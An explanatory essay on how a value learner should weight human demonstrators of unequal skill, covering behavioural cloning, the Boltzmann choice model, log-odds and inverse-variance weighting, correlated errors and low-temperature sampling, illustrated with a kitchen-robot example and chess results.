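# Which human demonstrators a value learner should trust and how to weight them

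## Learning from many people who are not equally good at the task

A value learner is an AI system that works out what people want from what they do. Its data may be recordings of people at work, their choices between two results, or their corrections to a machine's behaviour. Engineers use these systems because a goal is often hard to write down by hand, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020). Demonstrators are the people whose behaviour on a task goes into the data. They are rarely all good at the task, yet most methods assume that they are alike or close to perfect, as Pan, Lu and colleagues observe in *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026). A learner that drops this assumption needs a way to decide how much each person's behaviour should count.

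Companies now buy such recordings from ordinary people in bulk. Memories.ai, a San Francisco startup, pays contributors to wear small cameras while they prepare food, stock shelves or repair equipment, according to Shao's *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (2026). Shao also reported the company's claim that its network recorded more than a million hours in the first month of testing. Figure, which builds humanoid robots, gathered 16 million videos from 108 countries in four months, including some of cooking and cleaning, according to 张's Beijing News article *机器人开始向更多人类买数据* ("Robots start buying data from more people", 2026). People in India also earn money by filming their household chores, as Hadid described in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (2026).

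Suppose a kitchen robot has to learn to make tomato soup from recordings of five cooks. One is an expert and two are average. The fourth is careless and burns the onions because she wanders off while they fry. The fifth cooks well but puts chilli in every pot because he likes spicy soup. In the recordings, burning the onions and adding chilli look much the same, since most of the cooks did neither. The robot should never copy the burnt onions, but whether it should add chilli depends on who will eat the soup.

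### Copying the action or inferring the goal

A value learner can try to learn either a policy or a reward function. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as a 0.9 probability of lowering the heat when the onions turn golden. A reward function scores outcomes or actions by how much people want them, perhaps 1 for golden onions and 0 for burnt ones.

Imitation learning goes for the policy, by copying the actions in the demonstrations. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, is ordinary prediction. Zare, Kebria and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning*, describe how a model trains on pairs of situation and action until it can predict the action from the situation. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as small as possible:

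−(1/N) × Σᵢ wᵢ × Σ log π(action | situation)

The inner sum runs over every recorded step of demonstration i, and the outer sum runs over all N demonstrations. Plain cloning sets every weight wᵢ to 1.

This formula does not distinguish mistakes from good actions. If all five cooks supply the same number of recordings, and only the careless one leaves the heat up when the onions turn golden, the best-fitting policy leaves it up with probability 0.2. A robot that draws its actions from that policy burns about one pot in five. *Robo-ValueRL*, a July 2026 paper on robot training, notes more generally that imitation that ignores quality may fit good and bad segments alike. One mistake can also lead to further problems. Zare and colleagues explain that a cloned policy that drifts into a situation missing from the demonstrations has no data on how to recover.

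*Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) tested how real beginners' mistakes affect robot learning. One expert and five people without a technical background steered a simulated robot arm through household tasks. The beginners made mistakes without being told to, and policies trained only on their data often failed in every trial. The team then trained a standard imitation method on a mix of expert and beginner demonstrations. Average success over four tasks was 65% with all the data, 71% without the demonstrations known to be bad, and 73% when an algorithm removed only the faulty stretches. On the longest task, a seven-step kitchen job, removing the known bad demonstrations brought no gain (77%, against 79% with all the data), while removing only the faulty stretches raised success to 87%. An earlier method that discards whole demonstrations also averaged 87% on that task,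 but its results varied much more between runs. Removing only the faulty stretches had a clearer lead on a real robot arm that put broccoli in a drawer, where it succeeded in 70% of trials, against 45% for the earlier method. A bad demonstration can still contain good stretches, which is a reason not to discard it entirely.

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for the reward function that best explains what the demonstrators did. The robot then learns by trial and error to score well on it. A robot with the right reward function can look for its own way to make the soup, and might in principle cook better than the people in the recordings.

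Here a mistake does a different kind of harm, because the learner treats it as evidence about what people want. Many of these methods assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, so the chosen option must have a reward at least as high as every alternative. If the expert lowers the heat and the careless cook leaves it, each choice must be at least as good as the other. The learner then has to give both the same reward, and it infers that people don't care whether the onions burn. To avoid this, it needs a model in which people sometimes make mistakes.

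### The Boltzmann model of choice

The usual model takes its name from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work on gases used the same formula. People tend to pick better options, and they do so more reliably when the difference is large. Precisely, the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(β × reward):

P(option) = exp(β × reward of that option) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

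The number β is the person's rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random. As β grows without limit, the person's choice of the best option approaches certainty, and the model reduces to the strict constraints in the last paragraph.

Suppose a cook can either lower the heat, for a reward of 1, or leave it, for a reward of 0. The formula then reduces to P(lower) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β)). A cook with β = 0 lowers the heat half the time, a cook with β = 1 does so 73% of the time, and a cook with β = 3 does so 95% of the time.

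The formula covers whole demonstrations too. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice from all the courses of action the person could have taken. This is convenient, but they note that it is risky because nobody observes that set of options directly. If a cook leaves out basil because there was none in the kitchen, a learner that assumes basil was available will infer that the cook dislikes it.

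*Human irrationality* (2021) calls the Boltzmann model the most popular model with an element of chance in reward inference, but other models are also plausible. Under the Boltzmann model, mistakes become rarer as they lose more reward. A cook with β = 1 chooses wrongly 27% of the time when the difference in reward is 1, but less than 1% of the time when it is 5. A cook who isn't looking at the pan makes small and large mistakes equally often. Pan and colleagues use a measure that fits this second pattern better, defining a demonstrator's expertise level as the probability that a recorded action came from the best policy. A level of 0.8 means a lapse in one step out of five on average, regardless of how much reward is lost.

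Learners commonly use a single β for everybody. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the standard approach as one fixed value for the overall noise in human feedback. For the five cooks, that value would overrate the careless one and underrate the expert. Overrating looks worse than underrating, since *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting β too high is particularly harmful to reward inference. The obvious remedy is to give each person a separate β, but a learner can't determine it from choices alone, because doubling β and halving every reward predicts exactly the same behaviour.

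### Five ways in which people differ

Demonstrators differ in at least five ways that matter for deciding whom to trust. A person can do well on one and badly on another, so dividing demonstrators into "better" and "worse" is too coarse.

| Difference | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | How good the person's usual attempt is | The expert's onions come out evenly golden, an average cook's patchy |
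| Consistency | How much the attempts vary | The careless cook makes a fine soup on Monday and burns it on Tuesday |
| Awareness of limits | Whether the person knows which parts he or she does badly | One average cook leaves the seasoning to somebody else; the other guesses |
| Honesty | Whether the person is really trying to show the task | A paid contributor uploads the same clip again and again to collect the fee |
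| Aims | What result the person is after | The fifth cook wants the soup hot |

Skill is the best-measured difference between demonstrators. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced people steer a robot arm by remote control, each giving 50 demonstrations per task. Trained by plain cloning on the experienced pair's demonstrations, the robot moved a drinks can into a bin in 83% of trials, compared with 57% when trained on the inexperienced pair's. For fitting a square nut onto a rod, the figures were 59% and 22%. A network with a memory of earlier steps nearly closed the gap on the can (99% against 92%) but not on the nut (66% against 39%). How much low skill hurts performance therefore depends partly on the task and partly on the learning method.

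Consistency is different from skill. An average cook who always adds the cream too early, so that it curdles, is perfectly consistent. The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, so a learner using it would interpret this repeated mistake as a preference for curdled cream. The careless cook's burnt onions are easier to discount because she cooks them properly on other days. Consistency can also change within a single recording. Sojib and colleagues show a coffee-making demonstration in which the person does the first step badly and the second correctly, and they mention fatigue as one source of errors in long tasks. A single number per person is therefore only an average over good and bad moments.

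Whether people know their own limits matters when the learner can use what they say about themselves. If a cook admits to being bad at seasoning, the robot has a reason to ignore the seasoning and learn from the rest, which it would not have if the cook were equally bad at it but more confident.

Contributors who are paid for recordings may cheat. Figure checks each video with automated filters, and its *Introducing Index* describes a further stage in which human analysts audit samples from individual users for deliberate attempts to evade those filters. Auditing by user makes sense if someone who cheats once is likely to have cheated in other recordings.

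A difference in aims is easy to confuse with a difference in method. In one experiment, Sojib and colleagues collected 20 demonstrations of lifting a pot by its left handle, 20 by its right handle and 20 with errors. The method that theirs builds on identified all the faulty demonstrations and kept both ways of lifting. But it also marks a person down when their demonstration ends in an unusual final state, such as a pot of soup with chilli in it. That rule is reasonable if everybody wants the same soup, but it is wrong for the fifth cook, because the learner needs separate evidence about what he was trying to do.

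### Weight as evidence and weight as a say

Giving the expert more weight can mean treating her behaviour as stronger evidence about a goal that all the cooks share, or giving her more say over the result when the cooks want different things. Programmers may store each weight as a number beside a person's name, but no single set of numbers can serve both purposes.

The Boltzmann model shows how the evidential kind works. Suppose the learner knows that either lowering the heat or leaving it alone is better by one unit of reward, but not which. When a cook lowers the heat, the learner multiplies the odds in favour of lowering it by exp(β). This factor is about 20 for an expert with β = 3, about 2.7 for an average cook with β = 1, and 1 for somebody with β = 0, whose choice therefore carries no information.

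Now let the expert lower the heat while both average cooks leave it. Two factors of 2.7 make about 7.4, which is less than 20, so the evidence favours the expert by about 2.7 to 1. The robot should lower the heat, although two cooks out of three did not. (The calculation treats the cooks' mistakes as independent; if one average cook learned from the other, the second choice adds less.)

Now suppose the same three people sit down to eat. The expert likes the soup lightly salted, the two average cooks like it saltier, and all three care equally. If each has an equal say, the soup should be saltier. With the weights from the question about the heat, the expert would win again, by 3 to 2, and her cooking skill would determine how salty the others' soup is.

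No choice of weights can both let the expert decide the question about the heat and give all three people an equal say. The first requires her weight to exceed the other two combined, and the second requires all three weights to be the same. An unequal say may be justified, for example if the expert owns the restaurant or one of the guests has high blood pressure. But those reasons depend on who pays and who bears the consequences, which a record of how often each person picks the better option doesn't show.

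More data also affects the two kinds of weight differently. Extra recordings can make up for low reliability, since on a shared question three independent choices by an average cook with β = 1 carry as much information as one choice by the expert. But extra recordings can't determine how much the fifth cook's love of chilli should count.

Plain cloning ignores differences in skill and implicitly weights people by how many steps they recorded, because its formula sums over those steps. Mandlekar and colleagues found that their less skilled operators took longer to finish, so a slow beginner has more influence per demonstration than a quick expert unless someone corrects for length.

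Inverse reinforcement learning can mix the two up in another way. Fitting a single reward function to all the cooks assumes that they want the same soup, so the argument over salt becomes a question with one right answer. Because the expert has a high β, that answer favours her taste, even though no one decided that it should prevail.

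## The best weights when each person's reliability is known

When all the cooks want the same soup, their disagreements are conflicting evidence about a question with one right answer. Economists, political scientists and statisticians worked out decades ago how to weight such evidence when each person's chance of being right is known. They usually call these people voters, experts or judges, and a demonstrator counts as one whenever an action amounts to an answer, as when a cook lowers the heat.

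### From Bayes' rule to a weight

Suppose that exactly one of two options, A and B, is right, and that both are equally likely before anybody answers. Judge i picks the right one with probability pᵢ. If this judge picks A, that answer had probability pᵢ if A is right and 1 − pᵢ if B is right. By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies the odds in favour of A by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). If the judge picks B, the learner divides by the same number. Provided the judges' mistakes are independent, the learner can do this for one judge after another:

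odds of A = (product of p/(1 − p) over the judges who picked A) ÷ (product of p/(1 − p) over the judges who picked B)

A is the better choice if these odds exceed 1. Logarithms turn the products into sums, so the learner should choose A if the judges who picked it have the larger total weight, where each judge's weight is

wᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

This is the log-odds weight. No other rule makes fewer mistakes on average, because this one always picks the option that is more likely to be right given everyone's answers.

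Economists usually credit the result to Nitzan and Paroush's *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman also published it in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984), where they reported that Shapley had proved it in 1979. They later learned that researchers in pattern recognition and automata theory already knew the mathematics.

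Under the Boltzmann model, a person's log-odds weight is the rationality coefficient β multiplied by the difference in reward between the two options. The weight is β when one option is better by one unit of reward, and 2β when it is better by two.

### Five judges, worked through

In one example, two judges are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, recall that this example prompted Shapley's proof. With natural logarithms, each stronger judge has a weight of log 9 = 2.20 and each weaker judge has a weight of log 1.5 = 0.41. The three weaker judges have a combined weight of 1.22, less than that of one stronger judge. The two stronger judges therefore decide the outcome when they agree, and when they disagree, their weights cancel and the majority of the other three decides.

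| Strong judges | Probability | Equal-weight majority is then right | Log-odds weighting is then right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936 | 1 |
| One right | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 | 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Both wrong | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.6³ = 0.216 | 0 |

An equal-weight majority needs three right answers out of five. If both strong judges are right, it needs at least one more from the other three, and if only one is right it needs two more. Multiplying each row by its probability and adding up gives:

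- Equal-weight majority: 0.81 × 0.936 + 0.18 × 0.648 + 0.01 × 0.216 = 0.877
- Best single judge: 0.900
- Log-odds weighting: 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648 = 0.927

Equal voting is less accurate here than relying on one strong judge alone. The weighted vote is more accurate than that judge, even though three of the people it adds are barely better than a coin toss, because those three break ties between the strong judges. The two voting rules give different answers only when the strong judges agree and all three weaker judges oppose them. This happens about 5% of the time, and the strong judges are right in 24 out of 25 of those cases.

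The exact weights matter less than one might expect. Shapley and Grofman point out that weights of 0.26 for each strong judge and 0.16 for each weak one produce the same decisions, and so do 0.47 and 0.02. (Their own printed weights, 0.954 and 0.176, are logarithms to base 10, although the paper labels them as natural logarithms. The base makes no difference, since it scales every weight equally.)

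### How the weight depends on accuracy

| Chance of being right | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds weight | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

A judge who is right with probability 0.5 gets a weight of zero because their answers carry no information, like the choices of a cook with β = 0. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so the learner should count the judge's answer as a vote for the other option. A judge who is right 40% of the time is therefore as useful as one who is right 60% of the time, provided the learner knows which is which. The weight grows without limit as the probability approaches 1, so a judge who was never wrong would outvote any number of fallible ones.

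A judge's weight depends only on their own accuracy, but their influence depends on who else is in the group. Shapley and Grofman give the example of three judges with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. The third judge's weight is 0.85 and the other two have a combined weight of 0.61, so the best rule is to follow the third judge alone. If the first judge's accuracy rises to 0.65, the first two judges have a combined weight of 1.02, and the best rule is an ordinary majority vote, which is right 72% of the time.

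The number of weak judges needed to replace a strong one is larger than the ratio of their weights. Berend and Kontorovich (2013) proved in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* that log-odds weighting has a small probability of error exactly when the sum of (p − ½) × log(p/(1 − p)) over the judges is large. A judge who is right 90% of the time adds 0.88 to that sum, about 22 times the 0.04 added by a judge who is right 60% of the time, although their weights differ only by a factor of 5.4. Weak judges often vote against each other, so much of their weight cancels. A majority vote needs about 40 independent judges who are each right 60% of the time to be right 90% of the time.

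The formula also extends to more than two options. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), which combines the answers of several language models, derives the best weights for K options. If a judge's mistakes are spread equally over the wrong options, the weight becomes log((K − 1) × p/(1 − p)). With four options, somebody who is right 40% of the time has a positive weight, log 2 = 0.69, because guessing would be right only 25% of the time.

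### What the derivation assumes

The log-odds rule is the best possible only under three assumptions.

- **Known accuracy.** The learner knows each pᵢ. If it has to estimate them, Berend and Kontorovich note, no single rule is best for every possible set of accuracies, and a judge who was right in three trials out of three would receive an infinite weight.
- **Independence.** One judge's mistake does not make another's more likely. The multiplication in the derivation depends on this.
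- **A shared right answer.** One option is right for everybody. Nitzan and Paroush describe their judges as people with identical objectives and possibly different abilities. Shapley and Grofman exclude cases where people's preferences diverge so far that they could not agree even in principle on the criteria of choice, although they think that many apparent disagreements about ends are really about consequences.

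The assumption that both options start out equally likely is easier to drop. The learner adds the logarithm of the prior odds to one side's total, as if it were another vote. If lowering the heat is right in 95% of similar situations, the prior has a weight of log 19 = 2.94, more than the weight of one judge who is right 90% of the time. Berend and Kontorovich regard independence as the only truly restrictive assumption of their model, in which the accuracies are known and a right answer exists.

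### Numerical estimates

Some questions have numerical answers, such as how many minutes to fry the onions. Suppose judge i's answers are right on average but have random errors with variance σᵢ². If the judges' errors are independent, the weighted average has the smallest variance when each judge's weight is proportional to 1/σᵢ².

If the expert's estimates have a standard deviation of 2 minutes and an average cook's have a standard deviation of 4 minutes, the variances are 4 and 16. The weights are then in the ratio 1/4 to 1/16, which gives 0.8 for the expert and 0.2 for the average cook. The combined estimate has a variance of 0.8² × 4 + 0.2² × 16 = 3.2, which is lower than the expert's 4. A plain average has a variance of (4 + 16)/4 = 5, so here too equal weighting is worse than relying on the expert alone.

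In practice, errors are rarely independent. *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, a January 2026 paper, reproduces a table from Bates and Granger's 1969 study, which started the literature on combining forecasts. Over the twelve months of 1953, two sets of forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and averaging them reduced this to 150. If their errors had been uncorrelated, the average's mean squared error would have been (196 + 188)/4 = 96, so the two forecasts must often have missed in the same direction.

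To allow for this, the learner needs the correlation ρ between the judges' errors. For two judges, Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, give a formula that is equivalent to

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂), with w₂ = 1 − w₁

For any number of judges, the best weights are Σ⁻¹**1** ÷ (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**). Σ is the covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each judge's errors and how much each pair of judges' errors vary together, and **1** is a column of ones. If the judges' errors are uncorrelated, this reduces to inverse-variance weighting.

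### When a worse judge deserves more weight

Three cooks each estimate the frying time for a dish. The expert's errors have a variance of 4. Her apprentice repeats her estimate with an independent error of variance 1, so his errors have a variance of 5. The third cook learned elsewhere, and her errors are independent of the others' and have a variance of 9. Judged one at a time, the apprentice is more accurate than the third cook.

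| Rule | Expert | Apprentice | Third cook | Variance of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Inverse variance, ignoring correlation | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 3.05 |
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.89 |
| Allowing for correlation | 0.69 | 0 | 0.31 | 2.77 |

The best weight for the apprentice is zero, because his estimate adds only noise once the learner has the expert's. The third cook's errors, however, can offset the expert's. Inverse-variance weighting does worse than equal weighting here because it gives 80% of the total weight to the expert and the apprentice, whose estimates are in effect two versions of the same opinion. Weighting people by accuracy while ignoring correlation can therefore be worse than weighting them equally.

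The best weight can be negative for somebody who is usually about right. Suppose the expert's errors have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, another apprentice's have a standard deviation of 4, and the correlation between their errors is 0.8. The formula gives weights of 4/3 and −1/3. If the expert says 10 minutes and the apprentice says 13, the best estimate is 9. The apprentice tends to exaggerate the expert's errors, so an estimate above hers is a sign that hers is also too high. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, acknowledge that some decision makers might find an estimate outside the judges' range unreasonable, and they warn that such weights are extremely sensitive to small changes in the correlations.

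Copying distorts votes in the same way. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) considers one voter with a log-odds weight of 1, who is right 73% of the time, and 3,000 voters with a weight of 0.1 each, who are right about 52% of the time. The 3,000 always vote the same way, so they provide only one signal, and each of their weights should be divided by 3,000. Without that correction, eleven of them would outvote the better voter. Similarly, forty copies of one recorded clip provide only as much evidence as one.

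Partial copying is harder to see but can matter almost as much. Grofman and colleagues consider a large group in which everyone, including an opinion leader, is right 60% of the time when thinking independently, but each member simply follows the leader 20% of the time. When the leader is wrong, a member is right only by thinking independently and getting it right, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Because this is below one half, the majority will almost always be wrong when the leader is. The group is therefore right only about 60% of the time, whereas a large group of independent voters with the same individual accuracy would almost always be right.

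A similar ceiling applies to numerical estimates. If n judges each have error variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which never falls below ρσ². At ρ = 0.5, a thousand judges are no better than two independent ones. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) states more generally that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

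*Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, a review from July 2026, notes that different forms of dependence between votes can produce very different majority accuracies even when the pairwise correlations are the same. As a practical approximation, Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing the judges into blocs whose members influence each other, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then giving each bloc a log-odds weight as if it were one judge.

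### Adding a skilled judge or a different one

*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) examines choices such as whether the next adviser added to a group should be the most skilled person available. It defines a crowd as wise if a weighted average of its members' judgments has a smaller expected squared error than the judgment of one member picked at random. Some members can be more likely to be picked than others, so the definition also covers a comparison with somebody chosen mostly for past skill.

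They conclude that the best person to add is the one whose judgments differ most from the others', and that a less skilled judge can be a better addition than a more skilled one. Crowds outperform their members most when the members' errors are negatively correlated, so that one tends to be too high when another is too low, and second most when the errors are independent.

For example, suppose we take a plain average of the expert, whose variance is 4, and one other person. If that person is equally skilled and their errors have a correlation of 0.9 with hers, the average has a variance of 3.8. If that person is instead the third cook, who has a variance of 9 and independent errors, the average has a variance of 3.25. If the third cook's errors had a correlation of −0.5 with the expert's, it would be 1.75.

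Skill still matters. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds*, a later paper on the same problem, found that in large groups diversity trades off linearly against accuracy, so a sufficiently inaccurate newcomer is a bad addition, however different they are from the existing members. A crowd is also "wise" only relative to its members. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed a sports-betting experiment in which the participants were biased and the crowd was not particularly accurate. The crowd still counted as wise because its members did worse on their own.

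Diversity helps when people make different errors, but people from different backgrounds may still make the same ones. In the simulations and seven survey studies in *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, social diversity usually improved a crowd's accuracy only very slightly. For a small diverse crowd to do better, social identity had to predict people's judgments at least moderately well, and the groups' average estimates had to fall on opposite sides of the truth. The surveys rarely met these conditions. Recruiting cooks from many countries may therefore help less than their variety suggests, unless they make different mistakes.

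### Averaging probabilities or multiplying them

Judges sometimes give a probability instead of a plain answer. The linear pool is the weighted average of their probabilities. For each outcome, the logarithmic pool raises each judge's probability to the power of that judge's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales the products so that they add up to 1 across outcomes. With two outcomes, this is the same as taking the weighted average of the judges' log-odds.

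Suppose one cook puts the probability that a mushroom is poisonous at 0.001 and another puts it at 0.5. With equal weights:

- The linear pool is (0.001 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25.
- For the logarithmic pool, the odds are about 0.001 and 1. Their geometric mean is √0.001 = 0.032, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.03.

The cook who is unsure dominates the linear pool. The logarithmic pool gives more weight to a confident low probability, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that this may be why it typically does better on real-world data. The same property makes it fragile, because a single judge who says exactly 0 forces the pool to 0, whatever the others say.

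Both pools differ from the Bayesian calculation behind the log-odds weight. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets logarithmic pooling as averaging the experts' evidence, whereas Bayes' rule with independent judges adds it up. If both cooks started from even odds and examined the mushroom independently, the second cook's 0.5 means he learned nothing, and the right answer remains 0.001. If instead he saw everything the first cook saw and was not convinced, adding their evidence would be a mistake, and some kind of average makes more sense. We can't tell which case applies from the two probabilities alone.

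Plain cloning of the five cooks also produces a linear pool, in this case of their policies, although nobody chose that rule.

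## What copying everyone equally does

Cloning pools the cooks' policies because it minimises the average negative log probability of the recorded actions. If the cooks lower the heat in 80% of the recordings and the clone does so with probability π, its average loss is −0.8 log π − 0.2 log(1 − π), which is smallest at π = 0.8. However many actions there are, a clone with enough data and a flexible enough network gives each one a probability equal to its share of the recordings.

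When several people contribute, that share is a weighted average of their policies. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, write it in a form equivalent to

π(action | situation) = Σᵢ g(i | situation) × πᵢ(action | situation)

Here πᵢ is person i's policy, and g(i | situation) is the probability that a recording of that situation came from person i. Each person's weight is therefore their share of the recordings of a situation, which can vary between situations.

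### Unequal weights that nobody chose

Plain cloning counts every recorded step once, so it gives slower demonstrators more weight, sometimes much more. In Mandlekar and colleagues' Robomimic dataset, the two inexperienced operators took an average of 357 steps to fit the square nut onto its rod, and the two most experienced took 185. When Guo, Ren and colleagues, in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026), trained policies on equal numbers of demonstrations from the two pairs, the inexperienced pair supplied 66% of the training sequences.

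The weights also depend on which situations each person gets into. Of the 200 nut demonstrations by these four people, 21 include a second grasp of the nut, and the inexperienced pair made 19 of those. The robot therefore learns what to do after a fumbled first grasp almost entirely from the two least skilled people. This has some benefit, because people who never fumble can't show how to recover.

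*AWLS* (2026), a paper on robot control, tested the effect of pooling by mixing clean recordings of a skilled simulated controller with noisy ones. The added noise had cut the controller's success rate from nearly 100% to below 20%. The cloned movements spread over both the clean and the noisy patterns, and success fell as the share of noisy recordings grew.

### Why the average never beats the best demonstrator

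Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that if everybody contributes equally in every situation, a clone that reproduces the average policy never earns more than the best demonstrator. The expected reward of a decision is a sum of rewards multiplied by probabilities. The reward of an average policy is therefore the average of the individual rewards:

R(average policy) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ)/k ≤ the largest Rᵢ

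If three cooks season the soup correctly 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, the clone does so 60% of the time. More recordings from the same three cooks would not raise this figure, because the proof already assumes unlimited data.

The proof scores each decision separately. Over a sequence of decisions, a clone can do worse than every demonstrator. Suppose the expert always salts the soup at the start and an average cook always salts it at the end, so both make good soup. A clone that can't remember its earlier actions salts with probability 0.5 at the start and, independently, with probability 0.5 at the end. A quarter of its soups get salt twice and a quarter get none. A clone with a memory avoids this, because once it has salted at the start it can continue as the expert would.

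Averaging the actions themselves is even riskier. A robot arm's actions are numbers, such as how far to move in each direction, and a network that outputs a single action and trains on squared error learns the mean of the demonstrated actions. If half the demonstrators reach round the left side of a pot and half round the right, the mean movement runs into the pot. The best cloning method Mandlekar and colleagues tried learns a probability for each of several possible movements instead. When they made it output a single action, its success on data from several people fell substantially, with a 58% relative drop on a task in which two arms pass a hammer.

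### Low-temperature sampling as a vote

A clone doesn't have to draw its actions from the probabilities it learned. Language models usually have a setting called the temperature, written τ, which changes the probabilities before the draw:

new probability of an action = p^(1/τ) ÷ (sum of p^(1/τ) over all the actions)

Setting τ = 1 changes nothing, while lower values make likely actions more likely. As τ approaches 0, the clone always picks the most probable action. At τ = 1, the clone of the five cooks leaves the heat up with probability 0.2 and so burns one pot in five. At τ = 0.25, the probability is 0.2⁴/(0.2⁴ + 0.8⁴) = 0.004, or about one pot in 260.

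Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a majority vote among the demonstrators. They prove that a clone beats every demonstrator at all sufficiently low temperatures exactly when the most probable action under the pooled policy earns more, on average, than the best demonstrator. (Their formula for temperature is slightly different but has the same limit.) The vote removes whatever most people don't do, including the fifth cook's chilli.

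Suppose three people each correctly lower the heat 60% of the time when the onions turn golden. When they get it wrong, one leaves the heat alone, another switches it off and the third adds water. A clone trained equally on all three lowers the heat with probability 0.6 and makes each mistake with probability 0.4/3 ≈ 0.13. It is therefore no better than any of the three at temperature τ = 1, but almost always right at a temperature near 0, where it nearly always picks the most probable action.

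This is better than an ordinary vote among the same people. If each of them acted once, at least two would be right only 65% of the time. The clone has seen many decisions by each person in the same situation, so the luck in any single decision averages out.

Now suppose only one person is right 60% of the time. The other two are right 30% of the time, and both make the same mistake, switching the heat off.

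| Action | Strong person | Each weak person | Pooled policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the heat (right) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Leave it alone | 0.4 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Switch it off | 0 | 0.7 | 0.47 |

The clone gives the highest probability to switching the heat off, which is the mistake both weak demonstrators make. At a sampling temperature of zero it always picks that action, so its accuracy falls from 40% to zero, although one of its demonstrators is right 60% of the time. If the two weak demonstrators had made different mistakes, each mistake would have had a probability of only 0.23, and the clone's most probable action would always have been right. Weighting demonstrators by the log-odds of their accuracy would discount the weak pair, but it requires each person's accuracy, which cloning doesn't estimate.

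Sampling at low temperature can even improve on a single demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues proved this for a demonstrator who usually acts perfectly but sometimes picks an action at random. It fails for a cook who nearly always adds the cream too early, because low temperature favors the most probable action, which in this case is the mistake.

### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where ratings measure skill well. They trained neural networks with 50 million parameters on written records of games from the website Lichess, whose database for the period held about a billion games. The training data for each network included only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500 on the Glicko-2 scale, where higher numbers mean stronger players. The networks predicted the next character of the record and were not given a board, the rules or the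 players' ratings. To rate each network, the team had it play 100 games against the chess program Stockfish at each of three strength levels.

At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the model trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the best players in its data.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Across 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players, sampling moves at a temperature of 0.001 instead of 1 raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment. If different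 players blunder in different ways, the good move is still the most common choice.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 1500 model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. To check, they measured how widely players' moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times in a million games. Moves varied most in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500, which fits their explanation.

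The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. It comes from only three models, and the positions common enough to measure are mainly in openings and endgames. Varied moves also don't necessarily reflect independent mistakes, which the vote depends on. Both successful models topped out near 1500, so the results could also reflect a limit on how well a network of this size can play from written moves alone.

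The vote also isn't literal for most of the game. After about move 15 almost every position is unique, so the network can't count how other players handled it and must generalise from similar positions. The paper points out that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Specialists who record what they know

The limit on the average policy assumes that everyone has the same share of the recordings in every situation. Suppose one cook fries well and another seasons well. Each is right 90% of the time at their own speciality and 30% at the other's. The two jobs are equally common, so each cook is right 60% of the time overall, and so is a clone trained on equal shares of their recordings. But if each cook supplies 80% of the recordings of their speciality, the clone is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time, which is better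 than either cook, with no change in temperature. If each instead supplies 80% of the recordings of the job they do badly, the clone is right only 42% of the time.

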